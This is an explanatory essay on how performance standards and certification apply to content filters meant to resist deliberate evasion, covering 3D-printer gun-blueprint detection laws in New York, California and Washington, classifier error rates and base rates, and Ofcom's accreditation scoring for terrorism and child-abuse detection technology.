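# Certifying content filters against deliberate evasion: what performance standards can and cannot guarantee

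## What is being certified, and how is its accuracy stated?

A content filter checks each item passing through a machine or an online service and blocks or flags any that are prohibited. A familiar example is an email spam filter, whose targets are common and do little harm if missed. Governments have recently begun to write rules for filters whose targets are rare and dangerous. Those rules must specify how well a filter has to work and who checks that it does.

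In May 2026 New York enacted a law that could force 3D printers to refuse to print gun parts, the first of its kind according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026). California followed in September. In the United Kingdom, the regulator Ofcom can order an online platform to use accredited technology against terrorist content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. The UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), published on 4 September, sets the standard for that accreditation. Companies that run large AI models use misuse classifiers to screen users' requests and the models' answers, to stop a model from helping with something like a biological weapon.

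In all of these cases somebody wants a written assurance that the filter works. A performance standard states what a product must achieve and how to check it. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a given version of the product met the standard (UK law calls this step accreditation). Other safety products, such as smoke alarms, are certified too, but filters differ in that people who want to print a gun or share abuse images may study them and look for a way past them.

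### One print job, from file to refusal

The owner of a 3D printer downloads a design, often as an STL file, which describes the surface of an object. A program called a slicer cuts the shape into thin layers and converts it into geometric code, the list of movements the printer will make. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of the state's bill as it stood in June, describes two places where a manufacturer could build in a filter. A filter in the printer's firmware, the software inside the machine, would examine the geometric code. A filter in the slicer would examine the STL file, and the manufacturer would have the printer accept code only from that slicer.

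Either way, the file goes to a classifier, a model trained on examples to score each item on whether it belongs to the prohibited class. For printers, one possible method is to analyze shapes and dimensions. An engineering professor cited by the Los Angeles Times compares the general idea to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photograph.

Suppose the file scores 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means that the classifier rates it above a file that scored 0.60, but it need not mean there is an 83% chance that the file is a gun. The score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold, the score above which the filter flags an item. The filter would flag this file with a threshold of 0.80 but let it through with a threshold of 0.90.

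The last step is enforcement. A printer rejects the job, an AI company withholds the model's answer, and a social media platform may remove the post or queue it for a human moderator. A platform under a UK order may use the technology alone or combine it with moderators, according to the legal overview in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 1-3* (2026).

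Some detectors use hash matching instead of a classifier. They compute a short fingerprint of a file and look it up in a database of fingerprints from known illegal material. This finds copies, and sometimes near copies, of material that has already been identified. A newly made image or a new gun design has no entry in the database, which is much of the reason for using classifiers. The June version of the California bill required both abilities to some extent, since a detector had to draw on an inventory of gun files commonly shared online and recognise modified versions of them.

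### The classifier is only part of the filter

The June bill distinguished the "firearm blueprint detection algorithm", which evaluates files, from the "software controls process", which keeps the printer from starting a job until the algorithm has cleared it. The algorithm had to stay within acceptable rates of error, and the controls process had to make foreseeable attempts at circumvention substantially less likely. The enacted law, which GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, uses a single term for the whole filter, "firearm blocking technology", defined as whatever hardware or software can ensure that no job proceeds without an evaluation. The June bill's terms are more useful to an assessor because the two parts fail in different ways.

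Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, expects criminals to respond by either altering their designs or printing elsewhere. Altering the design is evasion, which means changing prohibited content so that the classifier misses it while the content still serves its purpose. If somebody distorts a gun file until the classifier passes it, but the printed part doesn't work, the evasion has failed.

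A person can bypass the classifier entirely by using a printer without a filter or by disabling the filter on their own printer. The June bill would have made disabling the filter a misdemeanor when the person intended to manufacture firearms. The term "circumvention" covers all these methods as well as evasion.

Testing the classifier can reveal something about evasion but nothing about the other routes. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of gun files, but one gun job in five goes to a machine where no check runs. The filter then stops 76% of gun jobs (0.95 × 0.8), and even a perfect classifier would stop only 80%.

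In the UK scheme, similarly, Ofcom or someone it appoints accredits only the detection technology. A platform must then connect that technology to its own posts, moderators and removal process before anything gets blocked. The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026) define an adversarial attack as manipulation of the input data, which is close to evasion as defined here, and list "circumventions of intended use" separately.

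### Counting the errors

A filter can flag a prohibited item (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative). It can also flag a permitted item (a false positive) or correctly let it through (a true negative). The usual measures of accuracy are ratios of these four counts, and the definitions in Ofcom's glossary are the standard ones:

- Detection rate = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). This is the share of prohibited items that the filter flags. Engineers also call it recall, or the true positive rate.
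- False positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives). This is the share of permitted items that the filter wrongly flags.
- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives). This is the share of flagged items that really are prohibited.

A false positive rate of 1% means that the filter flags one in every hundred permitted items. This rate is easily confused with the percentage of flags that are wrong, which has a different denominator, the number of flagged items, and can be a vastly different figure.

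Changing the threshold trades misses for false alarms. In an invented example, a classifier is tested on 1,000 gun files and 100,000 harmless ones. With the threshold at 0.80, it flags 950 gun files and 1,000 harmless ones, so its detection rate is 95% and its false positive rate is 1%. At 0.50, it might flag 990 gun files but also 5,000 harmless ones. At 0.95, it might flag only 10 harmless files but catch only 700 gun files. Lowering the threshold of a fixed classifier never removes a flag, so both rates can only rise or stay the same. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the filter along its existing curve, so getting a better curve requires a better classifier.

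A detection rate quoted by itself is close to meaningless, because a printer that refuses every job detects 100% of guns. A useful accuracy claim needs both the detection rate and the false positive rate, such as "95% detection at a 1% false positive rate", along with the threshold that produced them.

Choosing a point on the curve means weighing the harm done by each kind of error, which the curve doesn't show. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that more aggressive blocking will catch more innocent objects, and gave the Los Angeles Times the example of an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles a part for turning a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. The June bill in California called for standards on both kinds of error but forbade any standard that required a false-negative rate of zero. In the UK, the sample assessment questions in Ofcom's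 *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) make only the false positive rate mandatory and list recall among the other relevant metrics.

### When one item in ten thousand is prohibited

Now put the filter to work on 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are prohibited. Its detection rate is 95%, so it flags 95 of the 100 and misses 5. What happens to the other 999,900 items depends on the false positive rate:

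| False positive rate | Prohibited items flagged | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | about 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | about 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | about 49% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong because prohibited items are so rare, which statisticians call a low base rate. The filter catches 95% of prohibited items, but these are far fewer than the 1% of permitted items it flags by mistake.

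Written out, with *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for the share of all items that are prohibited:

precision = *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is very small, 1 − *p* is nearly 1, so half of the flags will be right only if the false positive rate *f* is about as small as *dp*, which here is roughly 0.0095%. For nine flags in ten to be right, *f* would have to fall to about one permitted item in 95,000.

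Every row of the table assumes a detection rate of 95%, so moving from the top row to the bottom one takes a better classifier. Raising the threshold would also lower the detection rate. The invented classifier above reached a false positive rate of 0.01% only when its detection rate dropped to 70%. On the same million items, it would catch 70 prohibited items, miss 30, and flag about 100 permitted ones, for a precision of 41%.

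The mix of items in a test can hide this. Suppose a maker tests on 500 prohibited and 500 permitted items, with the same 95% and 1%. The filter flags 475 prohibited items and 5 permitted ones, so the maker can truthfully report a precision of 99%. In use, on the million items, the same filter has a precision of 0.9%. The detection rate and false positive rate stay the same when the mix changes, as long as the items of each kind resemble those in the test. Precision changes with the mix, so anyone who wants to predict it has to estimate how much of the real traffic is prohibited.

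Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide. On the million items, the filter in the top row is right 99.0% of the time, while a filter that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after a flag. If human moderators review every flag at a minute each, 10,000 false alarms take one person about four weeks of full-time work. The moderators are then part of the filter, and their decisions change its error rates, so the classifier's error rates alone no longer describe the filter. If a printer automatically refuses flagged jobs, each false alarm prevents someone from printing a harmless object, such as a bracket or wall hanger.

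### What a certificate has to state

A certification standard must first define the prohibited class, because the detection rate for complete guns and the detection rate for single gun parts are separate measurements. California's law leaves the technical work to ASTM International, a private standards organisation, before the state's Department of Justice writes its own requirements. If ASTM has not published a standard by July 2029, the department can stop looking for one.

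A test method sets which items the tester uses, how many, and how the tester scores the results. A classifier usually does better on files it was trained on than on new ones, so the test files have to be new to it. When Ofcom consulted on its scheme, it set out what data independent performance testing would need and ways to reduce the risk that developers had already used that data. The number of items also limits how finely a test can measure a rate, which matters a good deal for a rate of one in 95,000.

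A certificate covers a particular version of a product in a particular setting, and a result for one threshold is not evidence about another. Judging by the sample application form in Ofcom's annexes, the setting can include the type of harm, the kinds of data the technology can process, the languages it supports, the platforms it runs on, and whether people review what it flags.

When attackers try to evade a filter, scope also includes a threat model, which states what the attackers know, what they can do, and what resources they have. Without one, "resists evasion" means little, because the same filter may stop a teenager who tries for an afternoon but not a specialist who has a month and a copy of the classifier. The sample form has no entry for a threat model. The draft standards come closest with an objective that the technology "can effectively respond to a wide range of adversarial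 attacks". How wide that range is would depend on the questions Ofcom sets for applicants.

Finally, a certificate needs a period of validity, which may end on a set date or with an event such as a new version of the software. In the UK, an applicant whose technology is already accredited would list the accredited version and every significant change since.

A useful certificate for a gun-blueprint detector might state that version 4.2, running in the firmware of one named printer at a threshold of 0.80, flagged 95% of the gun files in a specified collection, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. It might also state that a red team (people engaged to attack the system) with a specified budget and level of access found no bypass, meaning no repeatable method of circumvention, and that the certificate lapses after a year or at the next update. If any of these details were missing, a reader could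 not tell what the assessor checked. Even a complete certificate may carry little official weight. Accreditation only makes a technology eligible for consideration in an order and, according to Ofcom's draft, does not mean that the regulator has approved the technology or endorsed its use.

### Who does the checking

The most direct arrangement is for an outside laboratory to run the product on the laboratory's own test items and observe the failures itself. The laboratory then needs a supply of prohibited material, which is a problem for indecent images of children because possessing them is a crime. Gun files pose a milder version of this problem, and California's law exempts people from one of the state's civil liability rules when they distribute such files solely to develop or test blocking technology.

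In an audit, by contrast, the maker runs the tests and the assessor examines the evidence. In the UK, Ofcom backed an audit-based system and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The assessor gives each answer 5 points, 1 point or none. In Ofcom's sample question on overall performance, internal results from limited data earn 1 point, and 5 points require results that somebody independent has verified and validated. An auditor can judge whether the maker's tests were careful, but it is much harder to tell from documents whether the filter has a weakness that the maker never looked for.

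Under self-attestation, the maker declares that its own product meets the standard, without an outside assessor. California's June bill would have required such a declaration for every model of printer, including confirmation that the manufacturer had tested the technology. The final law only permits the state to set up such a system, according to the trade-press report *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026). A declaration gets most of its force from the penalty for a false one. The June bill allowed lawsuits against anyone who knowingly filed false information, which would deter lying but do nothing about a manufacturer that ran a weak test, passed it, and believed the result.

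## What have American laws on 3D printers asked of a gun-blueprint detector?

Neither New York's law nor California's yet specifies how many gun files a printer company's detector must catch, or how hard the detector must be to evade. Both require a standard later, if experts find one feasible. A failed Washington bill and earlier drafts of California's bill were more specific, and whoever writes the eventual standards will face the same choices as their drafters.

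| Text (all 2026) | Resistance to people trying to get past the filter | Missed gun files | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington HB 2321, January | A user with significant technical skill cannot defeat it | Some allowed | The maker, under penalty of perjury |
| California AB 2047, February | Effectively prevents evasion by a technically skilled user, though not perfectly | Some allowed | The state certifies the components; the maker attests to each printer model |
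| New York law, May | Safeguards to reduce the risk, not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |
| California AB 2047, June | Substantially reduces foreseeable attempts | An acceptable rate, above zero | The maker |
| California law, September | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified; may be the maker |

### Washington's undefeatable printer

Washington State's *House Bill 2321* (2026) would have required 3D printers sold after July 1, 2027 to have blocking features that reject gun files "with a high degree of reliability" and "cannot be overridden or otherwise defeated by a user with significant technical skill".

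The bill did not require a perfect success rate from the classifier, but it did require the controls that send every job to the classifier to prevent a skilled user from bypassing it. This distinction is clear enough when the user tampers with the printer. It is much less clear when a skilled user alters a gun file and the classifier misses it, because the wording allows the miss to be read either as one of the classifier's permitted errors or as a defeat of the blocking features. Under the first reading, evasion is acceptable as long as the classifier meets whatever detection standard the attorney general sets. Under the second, a single success by one skilled person would show that the printer had never complied.

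The difference could have mattered a lot to a manufacturer. The perjury clause covered only statements that the signer knew to be false, but the bill also made it a felony for a company to sell a non-compliant printer, with no mention of what the company knew. And a company could hardly have checked its own compliance on the strict reading, since tests can turn up ways of defeating a filter but cannot show that there are none. (Whether mathematics can do better is a question for later.)

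HB 2321 never reached a vote. The House referred it to the Civil Rights and Judiciary Committee on January 12, and the official list of actions, the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2321* (2026), has no later entry. BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026), a page from a bill-tracking service, marks the bill as dead on March 12. The legislature adjourned that day, according to NRA-ILA's *Washington* (2026), a notice from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. Later that month, the governor signed a separate bill, HB 2320. It strengthens the state's law on ghost guns, which are guns without serial numbers that police struggle to trace, according to Everytown's *Washington Governor Signs Landmark Bill to Address Threat of 3D-Printed Ghost Guns* (2026). Everytown, a gun-control group, also sponsored California's bill.

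### California's bill, February and June

As introduced on February 17, AB 2047 would have had the state certify detectors. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Firearms* (2026), an analysis from April, summarises the procedure. From January 2028, a state agency, probably the Department of Justice, would have taken separate applications for the classifier and the controls process. For a classifier, the bill required the company to identify the gun files it had used in the design, so that officials could judge whether the collection was thorough enough, and to give officials access for testing. For a controls process, the company had to submit software and, where relevant, hardware. The bill also required the state to revoke the certificate of any product that later fell below the standard. Printer companies could also have asked the state to inspect a finished model, and a favourable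 result would have protected them from civil suits under the bill.

Of the five texts, this one comes closest to full certification, with outsiders testing the product. Like Washington's, it set the standard against a skilled user, but it dropped the absolute requirement. The controls had to "effectively prevent a technically skilled user from evading" the classifier with a high degree of reliability, and the state could not require perfection.

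By June 15 state certification had gone, and manufacturers would attest to their own printers. The wording about attackers had changed too. In the summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the controls process now had to "substantially reduce the likelihood of foreseeable circumvention attempts", and developers had to run tests confirming an "acceptably low level of evasion with identified design files". (Read literally, the first phrase is about how often people try. The drafters presumably meant how often they succeed.)

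The two versions call for different tests. The February wording describes a person and leaves the methods open, so an assessor could hire technically skilled people and test whether they can evade the detector. The June wording describes a set of attempts, which someone has to define. A specialist may well have foreseen a method that appears on a forum the week after a printer goes on sale, while the printer company may not have. As the committee summarised it, the bill did not specify whose foresight counts.

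Suppose a developer takes 500 identified gun files, makes ten altered versions of each, and finds that the filter misses 50 of the 5,000. That is an evasion rate of 1%, and another laboratory could repeat the measurement. But the rate covers only the alterations the developer thought of, and the developer could have kept retraining the classifier until the figure was acceptable. Still, I think the June wording is better than Washington's bill in one respect, because a company could comply with it and show that it had.

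Some of the bill's supporters seem to have missed the change. Everytown's letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee still described a process to "evaluate and certify" the components. The police chiefs' letter, in the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Firearms* (2026), still described the Department of Justice certifying detection technologies. The committees' summaries of the June text include no certification step.

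The Public Safety Committee's staff could not identify any existing performance standard for a gun-blueprint classifier or for the controls around it. They also found it unclear whether the department had the technical capacity to write one, or even to judge whether an outside standard met the bill's requirements. The obvious candidate to supply an outside standard was ASTM International, a private standards body. Staff had information that ASTM would publish its standard only a few months before the department's deadline of September 2028, and they suggested allowing more time.

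### What California enacted

The Act that the governor signed on September 26 (Chapter 461 of the state's 2026 statutes) requires the department to check every quarter, starting by July 1, 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology on 3D printers. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own guidance or regulations, including minimum performance standards. The ban on selling printers without compliant technology begins one year after that, according to the text on GovBuddy.

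If ASTM publishes a standard in mid-2028, as the Senate staff expected, and the department takes its full 24 months, the ban would start around the middle of 2031. A standard published just before the July 1, 2029 cut-off would delay the ban until about mid-2032. If none is published by then, the department's duty to keep checking ends. The Act does not expressly forbid the department from acting on a later standard, but there is no assurance that it would.

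A standard sets out a test and a pass mark, and whether products can meet it depends mostly on how high the pass mark is. Recognising exact copies of known gun files is feasible today, since hash matching already does this for other kinds of file, but stopping a skilled user who alters the design may not be. The Act leaves open which of these has to be feasible, so when the department rules on feasibility, it will also partly decide how demanding the requirement is.

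The department must consult stakeholders. It may adopt all or part of the ASTM standard, add its own requirements or alternatives, and borrow from a standard that another state's government has published.

Much of the June bill is missing from the Act:

- the requirement to set acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives, along with the rule against demanding zero misses
- the clause on foreseeable circumvention and the developer tests that went with it
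- mandatory attestations and the public list of printers that have them
- civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation
- the crime of circumventing the filter.

The Public Safety staff had asked what that crime would cover, including whether any modification of a printer would count as circumvention. They thought hobbyists were fairly safe because the offence required intent to manufacture firearms. Without it, a Californian who disables the filter commits no offence under this Act, though using a 3D printer to make a gun without a state manufacturing licence remains illegal.

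The Act keeps a definition of blocking technology, which must be "capable of ensuring" that a detection algorithm clears every file before printing. The definition requires the check to take place but doesn't require it to be accurate, so a printer that ran every file through a useless classifier would arguably qualify. The Act leaves the question of how well the filter must work to the minimum performance standards.

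### New York's working group

New York put its requirement into the state budget, which the governor signed on May 27, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) reproduces the main part of the statute. Three state bodies, including the State University of New York, must convene a working group with experts in additive manufacturing, artificial intelligence and digital security, firearms regulation, public safety and consumer product safety.

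The group must recommend suitable types of blocking technology, minimum performance standards for the technology and its classifiers, and "necessary safeguards to reduce the risk of circumvention". That last phrase is weaker than anything in the Washington bill or California's drafts. Almost any safeguard reduces the risk, so the group has almost complete discretion over which ones to recommend.

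The 2029 start date given in news reports comes from adding up the statute's time limits and does not appear in the statute itself. The state has 90 days to convene the group, the group has a year to report, and the state then has nine months to issue rules. The sales ban takes effect a year after the rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). Counting from the signing, the ban would begin in late May 2029 if every step took the full time allowed.

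The New York requirement could take far longer to come into force, and could still do so after years without any rules. If the working group decides that blocking technology is not feasible, it reports this, and the state need not issue rules until the group changes its mind. The group has no deadline for looking again, and there is no final cut-off like California's.

Two other provisions would affect how a detector is built and tested. New York, like Washington's bill, counts machines that cut an object out of a block of material as 3D printers. A detector for both kinds of machine would have to recognise the same part in instructions for building it up and in instructions for carving it out, and testing it on one kind would be little guide to how it performs on the other. New York may also build a library of gun files, including scans of seized firearms, and must share it with printer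 manufacturers and qualified software vendors to help them develop detectors. This should improve the detectors, but assessors will have to look elsewhere for files the developer has never seen.

### Can a classifier recognise a gun part by its shape?

To measure a detection rate, testers must first sort the test files into prohibited and permitted. This is easy for a complete pistol but often hard for single parts, because the laws define some of them by their purpose, and an STL file contains no information about why someone is printing it. New York's definition covers a conversion part, which makes a semiautomatic weapon fire like a machine gun, if it is "designed and intended" for that purpose. Washington's narrower bill covered only conversion parts intended "solely and exclusively" for that use.

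Suppose 100 people print an identical small hook. Ninety want to hang something on a wall, and ten want to convert a gun. A classifier that uses only shape must give all 100 files the same score, so depending on its threshold, the filter either blocks every job, ninety of them wrongly, or lets every job through. A better classifier doesn't help, because the file doesn't contain the information that separates the two groups.

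Most real cases are probably less stark. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) gives examples of harmless objects that resemble gun parts, including pipes and the wall hanger, and a careful classifier might distinguish some of them from gun parts by small differences in dimensions. How much this would help depends on how many gun parts are nearly identical to harmless objects that people actually print. I haven't seen a count from either side.

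Unfinished parts pose a different problem. US law treats the frame or receiver, the main body of a gun, much as it treats the whole weapon. The June version of California's bill also covered "precursor parts", which are unfinished frames and receivers. Under the state's definition, a part qualifies if somebody could "readily" complete or convert it, or if a seller markets it for that purpose. A classifier can measure how complete a shape is, but deciding how much further work still counts as "readily" takes judgement, and the file doesn't show how the part is marketed. Courts are better placed to decide, because judges can look at what came in a kit and how the seller advertised it. In a law review post, *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, Barros Farrar cites the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, which accepted that "weapon" can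 describe an unfinished object whose intended function is clear.

Legality also depends on who is printing, since a licensed manufacturer may make parts that other people may not. New York handles this by letting people who hold both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence buy printers without the filter, once the attorney general has verified the licences. California exempts printers used exclusively for making entertainment props. Both rules exempt the printer itself, so the classifier needs no information about who is using it.

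A standard could define the prohibited class by resemblance, counting a file as prohibited if it is close enough, by some stated measure, to a design on a reference list. Washington's bill and California's drafts pointed in this direction when they required detectors to find known gun files and modified versions of them. A tester could then label every test file without guessing at anybody's intentions. But blocking a wall hanger that was close enough to a conversion part would count as a correct detection, so the false positive rate would not include it, even though its owner still couldn't print it.

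The industry also claims to be good at detecting resemblance. In an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, Julian Chultarsky, an account manager at Physna, which develops shape-matching software, said that "geometric search is mature" and ready for this use. Everytown likewise told California's legislators that the technology already exists. They may be right that software can find shapes similar to a given part, but neither statement includes an error rate, and Chultarsky's company could expect to sell the product. The Senate staff found no performance standard, so legislators had no agreed way to test the claim, although the technology could exist without one.

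People also disagree about where the classifier would run. The EFF and another privacy group argued that 3D printers lack the hardware to compare a job with an up-to-date database, so users' designs would have to go to the manufacturer's servers. California's drafts, however, listed a check inside the printer's own firmware as one option. Engineers could largely settle this by trying a classifier on ordinary printers. The result would matter for certification as well as privacy, because a company can change a classifier on its server without changing the printer that the assessor tested.

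### Which people would it stop?

A filter could serve its supporters' purpose even if experts can beat it. In its letter to the Senate, Everytown focuses on people such as a San Jose teenager whom police found with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. The police chiefs wanted to intervene before anyone makes the weapon, and stressed that printers let people who are barred from owning guns produce them. Barros Farrar describes supporters as betting that most would-be gun makers will give up if the printer blocks the job. On this view, the most important figure is the detection rate on popular gun files that people download and print unchanged. California's June bill included tests on identified design files, which were reasonably well suited to measuring something like this rate. None of the five texts called for a trial with ordinary users to see how many give up.

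The number of such people is uncertain. Everytown reports that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, but the starting number could have been very small. Federal figures show that recoveries of privately made guns of all kinds rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, but they don't count printed guns separately. In California, recoveries of ghost guns fell by 23% between 2021 and 2023, according to a state report.

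The critics' best argument is that people can share altered designs. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told the Senate that it takes very little skill to alter a design so that a filter misses it, and little skill to spread the altered design. If that is right, the filter mainly hinders the first person to get around it. If 950 of 1,000 would-be gun makers would give up when the printer blocks their file, and the other 50 would find a way around, the filter stops 95%. If one of the 50 then posts a working file and 600 of the 950 find it, the filter stops only 35%, even though the classifier and its test results have not changed.

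These numbers are invented, and the coalition's letter, as the committee quotes it, cites no tests to support its claim about skill. There may be no finished product to test yet. But the means of sharing do exist. The Public Safety Committee's analysis describes an organised online movement that designs printable guns and hosts the files for download. Supporters can answer that the detector's library would grow as new files appear, but its usefulness would then depend on how quickly it was updated. Bill Decker's trade association supports both states' laws, although Decker himself says of the technology that "it's not going to work".

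People can avoid the detector entirely by using a printer that doesn't have one. The California Rifle & Pistol Association expects criminals to buy their printers in other states. Both laws restrict sales but don't require owners to replace or retrofit the printers they already have. Decker puts the number of 3D printers worldwide at more than 3 million, so even a perfect detector would leave many printers without it.

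## How does the United Kingdom accredit technology that detects terrorist and child abuse content?

The UK already has a standard, which New York and California still lack. It includes questions for developers, a grading scale and pass marks. But the draft it is based on sets no minimum for how much prohibited content a detector must catch, and a product could pass under its scoring rules with very little evidence about deliberate evasion.

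### The power to order a platform to use a detector

Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom order the provider of a social media, messaging or search service to use accredited technology, through a Technology Notice, where Ofcom considers this necessary and proportionate. A notice can cover both public and private communications for child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content, but only public ones for terrorism content. Most of the controversy is about the power over private messages. Ofcom can also require a provider to use its best endeavours to develop or find suitable technology, but only against CSEA content.

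Before Ofcom can use the power, it must advise the Secretary of State on minimum standards of accuracy, and the Secretary of State must approve and publish them. Ofcom or a third party must then set up a process for accrediting products, according to Ofcom's plan for implementing the Act. Ofcom published its advice and a draft of the standards on 8 May 2026, and the UK government published the final standards on 4 September. The details below come from the May draft, so the final standards may differ in places.

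A notice binds one provider, so a determined user can move to a service that has not received one. Unfiltered printers create the same gap in the American laws, although people may be more reluctant to leave a platform their contacts use than to borrow a different printer.

### Sixteen objectives and four pass marks

Ofcom's draft groups sixteen objectives under four principles:

| Principle | What its objectives cover | Share of overall score |
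| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical performance | Performance metrics; quality of the data; reproducible results; comparison with expert human judgement | 30% |
| Fairness | Bias; data processing; whether people can understand the technology's decisions | 30% |
| Robustness | Secure development; consistency over time; recovery from failures; reliability across services and devices; threats | 30% |
| Maintainability | Risks from updates; quality assurance; data retention; customer feedback | 10% |

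Ofcom will set questions for each objective, and the developer answers them with documents. Each answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and nothing if the evidence is missing or appears misleading. The score for an objective is the share of available points that the developer earned:

score = points earned ÷ (5 × number of questions) × 100

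To be accredited, a product needs:

- at least 80 for the performance metrics objective
- at least 40 for each of the other fifteen objectives
- at least 60 for each principle
- at least 60 overall.

The last of these is redundant. The overall score is a weighted average of the four principle scores, so a product that scores at least 60 on each principle also scores at least 60 overall.

The large gap between 5 points and 1 matters more. A developer who offers limited evidence on every question scores 20 and fails. One who earns full marks on half the questions under a principle and 1 point on each of the others scores exactly 60 for that principle. So developers need strong evidence for a good part of each principle, but can pass with weak evidence, or even none, for the rest.

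The score for a principle pools all its questions instead of averaging its objectives. An objective with seven questions therefore counts for more than twice as much as one with three, and Ofcom can change how much each objective counts by adding or removing questions. It can do this without going back to the Secretary of State, because the questions are not part of the standards.

Some developers never have access to the data behind their detectors, often because possessing it would be illegal. The draft allows for this in three objectives: comparison with human judgement, bias, and data processing. If a developer has a valid reason for lacking the evidence, the assessor leaves the affected questions out of the score calculation.

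### A standard of accuracy without a required rate

The draft on minimum accuracy contains few accuracy figures and specifies no detection rate or false positive rate. A developer must evaluate the product using the false positive rate and other suitable metrics, show that it can detect the content, and use the results to decide that it suits its intended setting.

The grading criteria in Ofcom's sample questions mostly reward thorough evidence, such as large and varied test data, detailed breakdowns of errors and independent verification. A product with a false positive rate of 1% would raise a hundred times as many false alarms as one with a rate of 0.01% on the same traffic. Both could still earn full marks if their makers tested them equally carefully, unless the assessor judged one of the rates unsuitable.

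Ofcom defends its standards by saying it deliberately made them principles-based so that they could apply to both terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. The two are quite different to detect. One respondent to Ofcom's consultation noted that terrorism content lacks standard definitions and fingerprint databases, and that reviewers need to consider context to avoid deleting too much. The same flag may appear in propaganda and in a news report about it. A single required rate would probably be too easy for a product that matches copies of known images and too hard for one that interprets speeches.

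Still, Ofcom could have set a separate figure for each kind of technology, or at least a minimum. Without one, the assessor decides product by product what is good enough, and no one can infer a particular error rate from accreditation alone.

Even with a pass mark of 80, a product can pass despite a low score on one question. Ofcom's sample has five questions on performance metrics. A developer that has only tested its product's overall performance in-house, on limited data, would earn 1 point for that question. With full marks on the other four, it would get 21 points out of 25, or 84, and pass. This combination is unlikely, since full marks on the question about difficult cases also require independent evaluations, but the scoring rules do not exclude it.

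### How a product can pass with weak evidence on evasion

Objective 3.5, the last of the five robustness objectives, covers evasion. It requires sufficient safeguards against intentional and unintentional threats, and the technology must "effectively respond to a wide range of adversarial attacks and circumventions of intended use" without losing its integrity or accuracy. This requirement is demanding, but the pass mark for the objective is 40.

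Ofcom has yet to fix the number of questions, but suppose each robustness objective has five. On Objective 3.5, a developer earns 5 points each for two answers and nothing for the other three. The product scores 10 points out of 25, or 40%, which is exactly the pass mark for the objective. The robustness principle as a whole requires 75 of 125 points, so the product passes if it earns 65 of the 100 points available for the other four objectives. Good paperwork on secure coding, backups and server capacity can therefore make up for missing evidence about attacks.

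Ofcom's sample questions give a similar result with fewer assumptions. The three for Objective 3.5 cover how the developer reduces the risk of circumvention, how it adapts the product to new kinds of altered input, and how the product handles advanced adversarial attacks, with evidence from simulations. Grades of 5, 1 and 0, in that order, add up to 6 points out of 15, which is again 40%. A developer could therefore provide no evidence from simulated attacks and still pass.

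The robustness principle has 20 sample questions. Seven concern secure development, which mostly means protecting the developer's systems and data from intruders. The single question about advanced attacks therefore carries 5% of the robustness score and 1.5% of the overall score. Ofcom describes these questions as illustrative, and it could greatly reduce this weakness by asking more about evasion.

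A misleading answer scores zero for that question, the same as a blank one. An assessor who caught a developer in one misleading claim would presumably read the rest of the file more sceptically, but the draft has no rule that a misleading answer fails the whole application.

Full marks on the attack question would be worth something. The developer would need documented defences, regular testing, and records of how it simulated attacks and what happened. But the sample questions, like the application form, specify no threat model, so a developer could run a standard set of attacks that its product already resists and report an excellent result. (A later section takes up how to measure an attacker's effort.)

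The mark of 40 applies to every objective except performance metrics, so it is not a judgement on evasion in particular. There may also be a practical reason for a modest bar. If no product could pass, Ofcom would have no accredited technology to require in a notice. It could only require providers to develop or source their own technology, and only for CSEA content.

### Audit or independent testing

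In December 2024, Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* proposed two approaches to accreditation. The first relied on an audit of the developer's evidence. The second added independent performance testing for products that passed the audit. Ofcom or an outside assessor would have tested every product in a category on the same data, so that people could compare the results directly. By May 2026, Ofcom had chosen the audit alone.

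Three difficulties probably did much to decide how the United Kingdom accredits technology that detects terrorist and child abuse content: access to illegal material, cost, and the risk that test data leaks to developers. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025) gives the fullest account of the first two. The consultancy PUBLIC carried out the study between April and August 2025. It interviewed 24 people or organisations, including government departments, regulators, makers of detection tools, civil society groups and operators of other accreditation schemes. It also collected seven survey responses on costs and staffing, and reviewed Ofcom's documents, comparable schemes and public procurement records. The findings are PUBLIC's own and do not represent Ofcom's position.

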